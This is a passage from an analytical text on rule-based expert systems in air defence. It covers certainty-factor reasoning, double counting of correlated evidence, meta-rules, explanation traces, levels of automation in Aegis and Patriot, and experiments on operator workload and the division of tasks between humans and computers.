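If the pilot finally answers, the missing reply is no longer a fact, and the system should withdraw whatever it concluded from it. The deletion passes through the Rete network and cancels any rule that was waiting to act on that fact, but it does not undo what earlier rules have already done. If one of them added "possible threat" to working memory, that fact stays until another rule removes it, unless the system keeps a record of which conclusions depend on which facts. MYCIN stored only a running total for each conclusion. Without the missing reply, the other three rules give the track 0.60, but the system cannot calculate that from the total of 0.76 unless it also has a record that the missing reply contributed 0.4. The pilot's reply should also count as evidence that the aircraft is friendly, which requires another rule.

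### One fault counted twice

The figure of 0.88 combines three reasons for suspicion that may not be independent. Battle damage could disable both the transponder and the navigation equipment of a friendly aircraft, which would then fail to answer and stray from its corridor. In that case the first two rules would count one fact twice, and the damage might even explain the descent.

Heckerman illustrates this kind of error with the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands have died are weaker evidence if all three came from the same source than if they were independent. Certainty factors combine to the same value in both cases, because the formula has no term for how the pieces of evidence are related.

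The simplest correction for the track is to count only the stronger of the two related rules. The corridor error gives 0.5, and the descent raises the total to $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.80$. The threshold requires more than 0.80, so the system would not recommend engagement even before the returning flight was taken into account. Including that flight would lower the value to 0.60.

Heckerman shows that the formula for combining rules follows from Bayes' theorem if each certainty factor stands for a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a fact occurs with hostile aircraft as with all others. A positive certainty factor $a$ corresponds to a ratio of $1/(1 - a)$, and a negative one to $1 + a$. The track's four rules have ratios of 1.67, 2, 2.5 and 0.5. The first three multiply to 8.33, which converts back to 0.88, and all four multiply to 4.17, which converts back to 0.76. Multiplying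 the ratios is correct only if the facts are independent of one another, both among hostile aircraft and among all others, so the combining formula assumes this too.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every hostile aircraft is silent and outside the corridor. To match the ratios, 60 of every 100 other aircraft must then be silent, and 50 must be outside. If the two faults are unrelated, 30 of the 100 will have both, and the pair of facts has a likelihood ratio of 100/30, or 3.33. But if damage links the faults so closely that all 50 aircraft outside the corridor are also silent, the ratio is only 100/50, or 2. That is what the corridor error was worth by itself. (An officer who gave a missing reply 0.4 would probably be surprised to learn that this implies a 60 percent failure rate among harmless aircraft. People who supply certainty factors may not have likelihood ratios in mind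 at all.)

Failing to answer and being off course are especially unlikely to be independent among aircraft that are not hostile, because these aircraft are a mixed group. Airliners mostly answer and keep to their corridors, while damaged aircraft may do neither. A non-hostile aircraft that doesn't answer is therefore more likely to be damaged, and so more likely to be off course. Heckerman makes the same point about identifying an aircraft from its speed, size and heat. Even if those clues are independent within each type of aircraft, they cannot be independent when all the types but one are grouped together.

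Using probabilities does not by itself prevent double counting, since multiplying the three ratios without checking for a common cause still gives 8.33. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that a substantial part of the certainty-factor model is equivalent to probability theory with an assumption of independence. But probability theory lets a designer drop that assumption and describe how the pieces of evidence are connected, usually with a belief network. This is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. For the track, both "hostile" and "damaged" would have arrows to the missing reply and to the corridor error. A report of damage would then weaken both grounds for suspicion.

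Certainty factors handle competing causes badly. In Heckerman's example, a burglar alarm goes off, and then the radio reports an earthquake, which can also trigger the alarm. The report should reduce belief in a burglary, but a rule from earthquake to alarm, followed by a rule from alarm to burglary, increases it. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary creates another error, because it would reduce that belief even if the alarm had never sounded. A rule that lowers suspicion whenever a friendly aircraft has reported damage would fail in the same way. It would lower suspicion even of a track that had answered IFF and kept to its corridor, when there was nothing for the damage to explain.

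Within the certainty-factor method, the engineer can partly fix this by merging the first two rules into one: IF the track has not answered IFF OR it is outside its corridor, THEN it is hostile (0.5). MYCIN's builders noted that an OR inside a rule counts only the strongest fact, while separate rules combine their evidence. The merged rule gives the corrected total of 0.80, but it undercounts the evidence when the two faults are unrelated.

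Some of MYCIN's builders accepted such approximations because experts had to supply only one number per rule, where a sounder method required two or more, and because the program was making excellent decisions anyway. Heckerman replies that certainty factors force experts to judge in the harder direction, from effect to cause. People are usually more comfortable estimating how often damage silences a transponder than how strongly a silent transponder suggests an enemy. The first estimate is also more stable, because the second depends on how common enemies and damaged aircraft are. Shortliffe, who had helped invent certainty factors, later took much the same view, and in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* he and Heckerman conclude that belief networks overcome many of the older model's limitations.

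The extra estimates seem worth making for a decision to fire. Even if nobody knows how often damage disables a transponder, leaving damage out amounts to assuming that it never links the two faults, which is almost certainly wrong.

### How to read 0.88

On the likelihood-ratio reading, which fits MYCIN's formula for combining rules, a certainty factor of 0.88 measures only how far the evidence should change the belief that the track is hostile. The original definition encouraged people to read the number as a probability, because the two were close whenever a conclusion was unlikely to begin with. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that this definition was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine certainty factors. The probability that a track is hostile also depends on the base rate, meaning how common hostile aircraft are among all the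 tracks the ship meets. If one track in ten is hostile, a certainty factor of 0.88 corresponds to a probability of about 48 percent. If one in a hundred is hostile, the probability is about 8 percent. A fixed threshold of 0.80 therefore corresponds to different risks as base rates change.

A certainty factor can also reflect more than the strength of the evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that most of MYCIN's certainty factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. One rule gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because the bacterium is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. Some factors also reflected the rule writer's doubts about the rule. An officer might likewise give an attack-like descent 0.6 partly because ignoring a real attack could sink the ship. If the command then sets a low threshold for the same reason, it counts that danger twice.

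MYCIN's treatment recommendations depended little on the precision of its certainty factors. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With only 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1 available, the program's list of likely organisms changed in five cases, but its recommended treatment changed in just one. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three.

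The ship's system has less room for error than MYCIN, which usually reached a conclusion by a single rule and could cover several of the organisms on its list with one drug. The track's value comes from several rules together, and the choice between engaging and waiting depends on one cutoff. Few officers could say with confidence whether a descent deserves a certainty factor of 0.6 or 0.5, but taking 0.1 off each of the first three factors lowers the total from 0.88 to 0.79 and reverses the recommendation.

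Large rule sets have the opposite weakness, since enough weak rules can add up to near certainty. Eight rules with certainty factors of 0.2 each are enough to push the combined certainty past 0.80. MYCIN's builders learned of this from Mitch Model, who was studying certainty factors for HASP/SIAP, a program that interpreted sonar signals. Clancey had raised a related objection in 1976, when his colleague Victor Yu was writing meningitis rules with certainty factors as low as 0.05. Clancey argued that an expert who saw all the small facts together might find the combination absurd, whereas the program would just add them up. Yu replied that he believed his facts were independent. He had also objected that writing a rule for every combination would require far more rules. Both had a point, and their disagreement applies directly to air defence, where unusual combinations of facts are often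 important.

### Meta-rules

A meta-rule determines when or how to use other rules. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, a report for the US Army Research Institute, Hawley (1994) explains that air-defence rules often fall into blocks, such as those for identifying, ranking and engaging tracks. Meta-rules determine when each block runs.

The ship's system could use a meta-rule to close the ten-second gap: IF a track's value is above 0.80 AND the system has not checked for returning friendly flights, THEN make that check before running the engagement rules. A priority number could impose the same order, but the meta-rule includes the reason for that order and applies only where the reason holds. Another meta-rule could address the double counting: IF a friendly aircraft has reported damage AND a track is both silent and outside its corridor, THEN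 count only the stronger of the rules for silence and for leaving the corridor. This meta-rule covers only one situation that someone foresaw, whereas a belief network would represent the common cause directly.

Meta-rules can also conflict. A designer might add one that skips any check requiring a message from another ship when fewer than 90 seconds remain. If the list of returning flights is on another ship, a track that passes 0.80 with 80 seconds left meets the conditions of both this meta-rule and the one that orders the check. Someone then has to decide which takes precedence, and so whether to fire late or without checking the list.

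Hawley thinks that users who call an expert system "trivial" or "not robust" mean that it contains only simple rules and can't resolve complex situations by itself. Meta-rules help, but they become more complicated as they take on more of the reasoning that Rasmussen called knowledge-based. At some point they become too complicated for the program to handle, and a human operator has to take over.

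### What an explanation trace tells an operator

An explanation trace records the facts and rules behind a conclusion. The earlier table of the track's four facts is nearly one. With a good trace, the operator can ask how the system reached 0.76, or why it requested another IFF query, and see which rules it applied.

A trace is most useful for finding wrong facts. An operator who knows that the corridor moved an hour ago can see at once that the second rule used the old boundary. Removing that rule leaves 0.52, well below the threshold. Operators can also notice a rule that obviously doesn't belong, such as one written for a different coast. Neither check requires programming knowledge, but both take time.

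It is much harder to tell from a trace whether a rule is right. The entry "Outside assigned corridor, 0.5" shows that the system applied the rule correctly, but not who chose 0.5, what cases they had in mind or whether the figure allows for the danger of waiting. As the criticism of MYCIN's rules suggested, a rule usually doesn't include the reasons behind it, so the program can't display them. A bad recommendation can therefore come with a faultless trace, and the neat list of reasons may make it more convincing than it should be. Experiments are needed to show whether explanations help people catch errors.

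The trace also omits the common cause, damage, because no rule mentions it. An operator sees the missing reply and the corridor error on separate lines, each with its own number, so they look like two independent reasons. A trace also normally leaves out rules that did not apply. If the message about the returning flight never arrives, the operator sees three reasons for suspicion and a total of 0.88, but not the fourth rule, which could not apply without that message. Designers could list the unmet conditions that would change the recommendation, which here would put "friendly flight due back: not checked" next to the total.

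Hawley reported in 1994 that Patriot and the AN/TSQ-73, a command system for air-defence missile battalions, both used rules, but that programmers had written much of the logic directly into the software, where operators could not see it.

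## Dividing decisions between rules and operators

A command must choose which decisions the rules will make and which a person will make. It has four main options. The operator can make every decision, with the system offering at most a recommendation. The system can decide easy cases and refer hard ones to the operator. The system can decide every case but let the operator reverse the decision. Or the system can decide every case without giving anyone a useful chance to intervene.

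### Levels and stages of automation

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, described a ten-level scale of automation. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) adapted it for a primer on air defence in *The Human Side of Automation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of actions, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the operator. At level 8 it informs the operator only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it ignores the operator.

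The table applies the scale to the invented warship, on the assumption that its system can launch a missile.

| Arrangement | Approximate level | What happens to a suspicious track if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The operator decides everything | 1 to 5 | The ship holds its fire |
| The system decides easy cases and refers hard ones | 6 or higher for easy cases, 5 or lower for hard ones | The ship fires only if the system classes the case as easy |
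| The system decides and the operator may reverse it | 6 or 7 | The ship fires |
| The system decides everything | 8 to 10 | The ship fires |

The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6, because the system stops waiting for the operator's approval and acts unless the operator vetoes it. A distracted operator may let a missile through at level 5, but may let the ship fire on a friendly aircraft at level 6. Whether an operator can reverse a decision also depends on what the system has done. At level 7, an operator can easily correct a threat ranking but may not be able to recall a missile.

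A single number can hide large differences between parts of a task, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, gave separate levels to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. On the invented ship, the radar collects positions and the rules combine the evidence without human help. If the system then recommends engagement and waits for a person to order and launch the missile, automation is high in the first two stages, at level 4 for the decision and at level 1 for the action. The operator has full authority over the shot but depends on an analysis that nobody has checked. Parasuraman and his colleagues proposed judging a design first by its effects on people, including workload, situation awareness, over-reliance and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the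 consequences of a bad decision.

The division of work can also change during a battle. Hawley and colleagues repeat Sheridan's distinction between shared control, where people and the computer handle different parts of the work at the same time, and traded control, where one takes over from the other. A system that refers hard cases to its operator is sharing control. Control is traded when a Patriot operator switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode because a ballistic missile has appeared, so the operator has to judge when to hand over control and when to take it back.

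Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy doesn't require a human in the loop, although officials and analysts often say it does. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't prescribe a level. Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, complained in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, that the 2012 version left "appropriate" undefined. The 2023 version, which Deptula quotes in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, as long as it needs no further input once activated. Older equipment can already work this way. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

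### How a case becomes routine

A system that refers hard cases to operators has to identify them by something it can measure, because it cannot detect whether a case calls for knowledge-based reasoning in Rasmussen's sense. Its designers might list easy categories in advance, such as tracks that have given a valid civil IFF code inside an air route. They might let the system keep any track whose certainty factor is close to 1 or -1 and refer those in between, or have it refer every track for which a fact is missing or two rules conflict. A command can also reserve some decisions for operators, however clear the evidence looks, because a mistake would be so serious. For example, it might let the system remove a track from the threat list but not fire at one.

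All of these tests are also rules, so they can fail on unforeseen cases, just like the rules whose use they control. In particular, a test based on agreement among cues can pass a case that no one has met before.

Suppose a system handles a track by itself if the track has a civil IFF code, follows an air route and flies at an airliner's speed and height. An enemy then sends a large drone along the route at three in the morning with a copied code. The drone meets all four conditions, so the system classes it as a routine airliner and no operator examines it. An officer might have noticed that no airline flies that route at that hour, but the system's test doesn't include schedules.

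Certainty factors can produce the opposite mistake. A damaged friendly aircraft that is silent, off course and descending reaches 0.88 on the invented ship's rules. If the ship lets the system act on its own above 0.80, the evidence looks strong enough for the system to handle this case without the operator. The operator instead gets the simpler case of a healthy friendly aircraft that has only strayed from its corridor, which scores 0.5.

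Crews can more easily notice when the test refers trivial cases to them than when it leaves difficult ones to the system, because they see only the cases referred to them. If 28 of the 30 referrals in a watch are trivial, the crew has good reason to ask for a test that refers fewer cases, but nothing on the screen shows which difficult cases that test would hide. Sending operators a random one in fifty of the cases the system treats as routine would help a command estimate how often the test fails. It would still miss 98 percent of the individual failures and take up some of the attention the system was meant to save.

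The test also affects how operators divide their attention among the cases they see. Hawley cites a 1993 experiment by Adelman and colleagues in which an expert system guided people through a simulated air-defence task. The participants left more tracks to the machine and had more time to examine high-priority ones, but they handled less critical but still important situations worse than people without the aid.

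### Operators who write the rules

Operators have more control over the division of work if they write the test themselves. John Gersh and Bruce Hamill of Johns Hopkins University studied this method, which they called rule-based supervisory control. Hawley explains that the operator gives the system commands as IF-THEN rules, watches how the system applies them and adjusts them as needed.

Unlike an ordinary order, which concerns a track already on the screen, a rule applies to any track that meets its conditions, including tracks that have not appeared yet. A rule therefore lets the officer decide earlier and with more time to think, but without seeing the case.

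The US Navy's Aegis ships use a version of this method. Their crews write "doctrine statements", which are rules for the ship's computer rather than general tactical guidance, the usual meaning of "doctrine". Montgomery, drawing on a 1987 article by Gersh, describes them as if-then statements that an operator enters at a console. The conditions can refer to a track's position, course, speed, identity and IFF response, and to whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for combat-system documentation, describes a "doctrine management function" through which people insert doctrine to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

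*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) gives a fuller account, based on a visit to an Aegis simulation centre and an interview with Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS *Ramage*. Aegis has four settings for engagements. In manual, a person directs each engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer prepares part of the firing solution, and Auto SM automates more of the process, but both still require a person to act before the ship fires. In Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that meets the doctrine statement's conditions unless someone intervenes. Auto SM is close to level 5 on Sheridan's scale, and Auto-Special is around level 6 or 7.

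A crew can use different settings for different threats, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may arrive with less warning. A doctrine statement therefore sets both the class of tracks and the degree of automation. In effect, the crew writes the rule for which actions the system may take alone and which it must refer to an operator.

Starting months before a ship sails, a doctrine review board of officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the mission, the region and intelligence on likely threats, then recommends a set of doctrine statements to the captain. The captain approves them, and only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless he or she has delegated that power in writing to the officer in charge of the watch. Activation takes seconds. Crews can prepare one package for times when they can examine each threat and another for attacks with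 too many threats to handle individually. When the ship reaches its area, the crew first checks whether anything in the local environment would trigger the doctrine in peacetime. During this test, a key-operated switch cuts off the missiles so that a faulty statement cannot launch one.

Galluch's crew demonstrated each setting for Scharre on a simulated track. A manual engagement took under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half that time, and Auto-Special fired within seconds. In Auto-Special, an officer kept a hand on the cutoff key and turned it back as soon as the missile launched. In a final run, the crew destroyed the missile in flight after the computer had launched it. The crew was practised and the targets were simple, but the demonstration shows how much control a crew can retain at a high level of automation.

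Galluch said he had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no doctrine active. He thought manual control worked for one or two threats, but not when a watch team of ten or twelve was also controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats.

In Montgomery's interviews, however, Aegis operators did not fully trust the system to act without their approval, partly because they did not understand the interactions between the doctrine statements their crews had written. They also knew that coastal clutter and a turbulent atmosphere could make the radar report false objects or miss real ones. On this point the paper cites a former air-defence instructor at the Navy's surface warfare school, so the problem may not be confined to beginners. Montgomery nevertheless argues that waiting for human approval is becoming more dangerous as missiles get faster.

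In the worst Aegis accident, people made the decision to fire. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, in a gun battle with Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, although it was on a commercial route and was sending a civil IFF signal. Scharre argues that the system should not have fired under well-written doctrine, but that depends on which facts the doctrine used. A statement that exempted any track with a civil IFF response would have protected the airliner, while one that relied on the identity the crew had assigned would have repeated their mistake in less time.

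### Patriot and Hawley's proposal

Operators of the AN/TSQ-73 and Patriot had much less influence over the rules. Hawley and colleagues describe how the AN/TSQ-73 recommended which weapons to use against which threats, and could generate the commands for an air battle automatically if its operators allowed it. Patriot put similar logic into the weapon system itself. Much of this logic was hard-coded in both systems, so operators could choose a mode but could not see most of the rules that applied in it.

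Scharre draws the same contrast for the Patriot of 2003, the year its batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Its operators had a handful of modes whose rules others had written years earlier, so the automation reflected the intentions of designers and testers, whereas Aegis doctrine reflected the captain's.

A person can take part in a decision without controlling it. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, operators had to respond to the machine's decisions with a series of keyboard entries and switch actions that Hawley thought the machine could have done better. He compared them to the log entries that earlier designers had required in the hope of keeping operators alert, but that people could make without thinking about what they meant. A system could score 5 on Sheridan's scale because someone must press a button, even if that person has no real basis for refusing.

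Hawley liked the idea of rule-based supervisory control but doubted that writing and rewriting rules during a battle was the best way to use it. In his variant, operators start with a common set of rules for the whole command-and-control task. Before the battle, they keep some rules for themselves and leave the rest to an expert system embedded in the command computer. They also set the values in the machine's rules to suit local conditions. During the battle, they can change those values, take rules back or hand more over. Planners can write new rules to correct repeated failures, but only during a lull.

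Applied to Patriot, this would have let operators choose any degree of automation between its semi-automatic and automatic modes, and vary it by task and by track. An operator might identify some tracks almost manually but let the machine engage them automatically once identified. Another might leave both steps to the machine for ballistic missiles. The crew would watch figures on how well the defence was working, and change the split or the values if the results were poor. They would also set when the expert system contacted them and in what form.

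In Hawley's plan, the expert system would be able to handle everything, and operators would take back the parts they wanted. Any rule that nobody had considered would therefore stay assigned to the system. If operators instead started with all the rules, a crew in a sudden attack might not have time to hand over enough of them. Even a deliberate split can mislead operators. If a person identifies a track and the system then engages it automatically, the person has in effect decided to fire, perhaps while thinking of it only as labelling.

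Hawley's team was building a simulator on an ordinary PC to study such questions. The first prototype, completed in January 1993, ran the decision logic of the AN/TSQ-73 in real time. A second would add adjustable displays and measures of operator performance. The third would add CLIPS, a rule engine from NASA, to make the division of rules movable. To avoid months of training, the team planned a simplified air-defence game that people could learn to play consistently in two or three days. The contract ended for lack of funds before the team could finish the third prototype and test the movable division.

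Hawley did not claim to know how the tests would have turned out. In theory, operators who can choose their own level of automation will stay involved enough to understand the situation and do enough manual work to keep their skills. He noted that he had no evidence for either claim. Nobody knew how much involvement was enough, or whether operators would choose their level of automation so rationally.

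### How well people manage rules

Gersh and Hamill (1992), in *Cognitive engineering of rule-based supervisory control systems*, observed people using rule-based supervisory control to perform a task in a changing environment, and varied the displays and controls. They compared showing a rule's values as numbers or graphics, and changing them by typing or direct manipulation. On a radar screen, for example, an operator might type a new distance of 25 miles or drag a circle inwards to that distance. Gersh and Hamill also tested people with and without a display of past actions. The displays and controls affected how people used the automation, and the way they used it could affect their overall performance.

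*Effects of controls and displays on the use of rule-based supervisory control* (1993) reports that direct manipulation could lead people to change the values in their rules more often as conditions changed, and to use the resulting automatic responses more effectively. So operators who leave an outdated value in place may have noticed the problem but found the value inconvenient to change, which designers can fix more easily than inattention.

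The result is useful, but it covers only changes to values in existing rules, a much smaller task than writing a new rule. It does not show that people can predict how a new rule will interact with others. Because the study compared one interface with another, it also cannot show whether operators do better with such rules than by handling each case themselves.

### Rules under time pressure

The best argument for letting operators change rules during a battle is that they know things the rule writers could not. They may know that a corridor moved an hour ago, or that the oil company has added a flight. If they can't change the rules to reflect this, they have to remember to correct the system each time, which adds to their workload. Writing rules may also help them understand what the system is doing. Hawley cites Hopkin, a specialist in air traffic control, who saw a "large cognitive difference"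 between controllers who develop a solution and those who choose one from a computer's list. If the same is true of rules, operators who divide up a ready-made set, as in Hawley's variant, may understand it less well than operators who wrote their own.

But writing a rule takes attention when the operator has the least to spare. Suppose entering and checking a rule takes 90 seconds, and the rule then saves 15 seconds on each track it handles. The operator is no better off until the seventh track. During those 90 seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second comes 22.5 km closer. The rule is most useful in a mass attack, when looking away is also most dangerous.

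Changing the division of work also has drawbacks. Hawley cites Kirlik's 1993 research on aids that take over tasks from an operator. The operator has to program the aid, switch it on and off, and develop a strategy for when to use it. That strategy was the strongest influence on whether people used the aid and whether it helped. Another 1993 article warned that operators can lose track of which mode a system is in, so a flexible system may leave them with more work than a fixed one.

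Rules can also interact in ways their writers do not expect. A ship might have one rule that allows automatic fire at fast, low tracks without an IFF reply, and another that requires manual control in the sector where friendly aircraft return. A damaged aircraft returning fast and low through that sector without an IFF reply meets the conditions of both, so the crew must know which rule takes precedence. A set of 10 rules has 45 pairs that could conflict, and a set of 30 has 435. Adding one more rule to the 30 creates 30 new pairs to check, as well as new combinations of three. Montgomery's interviews suggest that crews find such interactions hard to follow even when they have had months to prepare.

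A mistaken rule can also do more damage than a mistaken order to fire, because the order affects one track while the rule affects every track that fits it until someone notices the mistake. An Aegis crew can test its prepared doctrine with the missiles cut off, but a crew under attack cannot safely disable its weapons to test a new doctrine statement.

Preparing rules before a battle is therefore much easier to justify than composing them during one. Activating a tested package requires little attention and keeps the captain's judgement in the rules. Adjusting a value is a reasonable compromise, and the 1993 experiment suggests that good controls help people do it better. But moving a boundary by even five miles may bring an air route inside it, so the display should show which current tracks a change would affect before the operator confirms it.

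## Effects on workload and on catching errors

Suppose an operator makes 60 decisions an hour and spends 20 seconds on each, for a total of 20 minutes. If a rule-based system takes over the 48 routine decisions and the operator never checks them, the operator gains 16 minutes an hour. Checking each one for 8 seconds takes 6.4 minutes and reduces the gain to 9.6 minutes. If the operator can check an answer only by working it out again, each check takes the full 20 seconds and the operator gains no time.

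In general, the time saved is

$$G = n(t - c) - s$$

where $n$ is the number of decisions the system takes over, $t$ is the time each one used to take, $c$ is the time the operator spends checking it, and $s$ is whatever time the system demands for itself.

A saving of 16 minutes, divided evenly among the 12 complex decisions, would give the operator 80 more seconds for each, and a saving of 9.6 minutes would give 48. But the system saves a few seconds at a time over the hour, while complex decisions may arrive close together. If an attack brings eight of them in two minutes, the operator cannot use the time saved half an hour earlier.

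### The time the system itself takes

Kirlik's research suggests that setting up an aid also takes time. If an operator spends ten minutes choosing and adjusting rules at the start of a four-hour watch, the time the aid saves falls by an average of 2.5 minutes per hour.

Alerts can cost much more. McFarlane and Berger, in *The HSI Implications of a New Naval Combat System Alerting Technology*, describe the identification supervisor on an Aegis ship, who keeps track of the identity of hundreds of contacts. In a 1996 exercise, these supervisors received an alert every 11.5 seconds on average, or about 313 an hour. If it takes only two seconds to read and dismiss an alert, that is more than ten minutes an hour, which would wipe out the 9.6 minutes left after brief checking. The rate had fallen by 2004, but McFarlane and Berger thought that the total work of handling alerts had grown. (They worked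 for Lockheed Martin, which was developing a replacement for the alert system.)

The replacement moved messages about equipment status out of the alert queue, showed the operator the whole queue and let the operator choose which alert to open. It also restored the earlier display when the operator finished with an alert. Lockheed Martin tested it on 20 experienced operators, who each worked through two 35-minute scenarios with about 250 tracks, using the existing alert system in one and the new system in the other. During the busiest 10 to 15 seconds, when an alert arrived every second, operators got to the alerts sooner with the new system.

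The operators also said that their situation awareness was better with the new system, but their scores on a test of it did not differ significantly between the two systems. They filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, but the published results don't include the scores. Responding faster to alerts is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the operators had more attention to spare.

### Two early air-defence experiments

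*Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) reports a pilot experiment for the US Army that directly tested the division of work between human and computer. The 24 participants were recruited from schools and universities in Virginia, and none were trained for the task. Aircraft symbols moved down a screen for about a minute before they came within range, and participants had to decide which ones were hostile. Participants earned six cents for each correct answer.

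The computer judged each aircraft by four cues, such as whether it was in a safe corridor. Each cue was right 60 percent of the time. The participants could also use a fifth cue, the side of the screen on which the aircraft appeared, which was right 76 percent of the time. This cue represented something that operators know but the rule writers left out. Nobody told the participants how reliable the cues were, so they had to learn this from practice.

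Each participant worked under three arrangements. In the manual arrangement, the participant identified every aircraft. In the override arrangement, the computer identified every aircraft and the participant could reverse its decisions. In the screening arrangement, the computer identified an aircraft if at least three of its four cues agreed, and left ties to the participant. At low load, six aircraft were on the screen at a time, with a new one every 11 seconds. At high load, fifteen were on the screen, with a new one every 4 seconds.

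The researchers focused on ties, where the computer alone could only guess. The best response was to follow the fifth cue, and the table shows how often people did.

| Arrangement | Best response, low load | Best response, high load |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| Screening | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Override | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| Computer alone (calculated) | 50% | 50% |

People improved on the computer's performance under every arrangement. At low load, there was no detectable difference between the arrangements. At high load, screening was clearly better than manual control ($p = 0.005$) and probably better than override, though the latter difference was not significant by the usual standard ($p = 0.074$). Chinnis and colleagues concluded that human help keeps its full benefit under heavy load only if the computer chooses which cases need it.

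Their evidence that load has no effect under screening is weaker than they suggest. They report a test statistic of exactly zero for the difference, which can't be right, since the average number of best responses fell from 49.1 to 48.2 out of 68. Recalculating it from the individual scores gives about 0.46. That still isn't evidence of a real decline, but with only 24 participants, the data are compatible with a decline of up to seven percentage points.

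A more serious problem is that the scores cover only the ties, the cases to which screening drew people's attention. Ties made up about 35 percent of all aircraft. In another 20 percent, the computer's cues split three to one and the fifth cue supported the minority. The computer gave these aircraft confident labels but was right only about 42 percent of the time, while someone who followed the fifth cue would have been right 58 percent of the time. Participants could reverse the computer's labels, but they would have missed these cases if they had learned to look only at the ties. The report gives no separate scores for them.

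All three researchers also worked on a later experiment, reported in *Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance* (Adelman, Cohen and colleagues, 1993). It found that operators handled less critical cases worse, a problem that Hawley reported and that the 1985 scoring could not reveal. Operators did better on those cases with an interface that let them choose where to look. Being able to write rules improved performance with every interface, but by less than the researchers had expected.

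The results of the two experiments are compatible. A referral system helps operators with the cases it refers, but it also leads them to give less attention to everything else. Whether the benefit outweighs this loss depends on how many important cases the system fails to refer, and neither experiment was designed to estimate that number for a real battle. Both experiments are more than thirty years old, and the 1985 participants were civilians with a few hours' practice.

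### Recent measurements of workload

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) measured workload and accuracy with and without recommendations. For each of 120 missions, 142 students had to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The importance of each factor changed from mission to mission, and obstacles such as traffic could alter a vehicle's scores. The computer recommended a vehicle for half the missions and was right 82.5 percent of the time.

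The students chose correctly in 89 percent of missions with recommendations and 85 percent without. With recommendations, they also did better than the computer alone, so they must have rejected some of its bad advice. Their correct decisions took 16.1 seconds on average with recommendations and 17.4 without. Their NASA-TLX ratings showed no difference in workload.

Saving 1.3 seconds per decision adds up to only 78 seconds over 60 decisions. The recommendations could not save the students close to the 16 minutes in the example at the start of this section, because the students still had to make every decision. To save that much time, a system has to make the decisions itself, and the operator has to leave most of them unchecked.

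The experiment also tested the effect of explanations. One group of students saw no extra information, a second saw the scores the computer had calculated for each vehicle, and a third also saw how it had calculated them. Average workload ratings were 51 with no extra information, 59 with the scores alone and 53 with the scores and the calculation. Students were also slowest to make correct decisions when they saw the scores alone. A partial explanation can therefore be more work than a fuller one, perhaps because the user has to reconstruct the missing steps. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the simple symbols in the fuller display. Extra information made the students' choices more accurate only when it came with a recommendation.

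A trial in a German hospital offers a comparison with real emergencies. In *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues (2026) tested TraumaFlow, a tablet program that applies treatment guidelines to severely injured patients. It prompts the doctor for information as treatment proceeds, recommends next steps and fills in most of the record. Earlier tests in simulated emergencies had found that it reduced stress.

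In the hospital, the average workload score was 35.0 with TraumaFlow and 34.7 without it, measured with the version of the NASA questionnaire that omits the paired comparisons. The comparison is weak because there were 30 cases with the program but only 10 without, and the researchers did not assign cases at random. With so few cases, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of ten points in either direction. Some doctors said that the frequent prompts and detailed questions added to their effort. Many of the doctors had little practice with the program, and ten of the 18 used it only once.

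TraumaFlow may still have been worth using. The researchers recorded 74 recommendations for steps the team had not yet taken. The team acted on 37 percent of these, including reminders to set up a second intravenous line and to complete the physical examination, and might otherwise have overlooked them. Another 16 percent were inappropriate, such as tetanus boosters for patients without open wounds. The team neither followed nor discussed the remaining 47 percent, which most often concerned tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. Some of those omissions may have been reasonable, but because the team did not discuss the prompts, there is no evidence that it considered them.

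An aid can therefore improve operators' work without providing the lighter workload promised for military systems.

### The US Air Force's DASH trials

The best-known recent military tests are the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They tested newer AI tools, so they provide only indirect evidence about rule-based expert systems, but the Air Force makes much the same claim for these tools as Martin's review made for expert systems in the 1980s.

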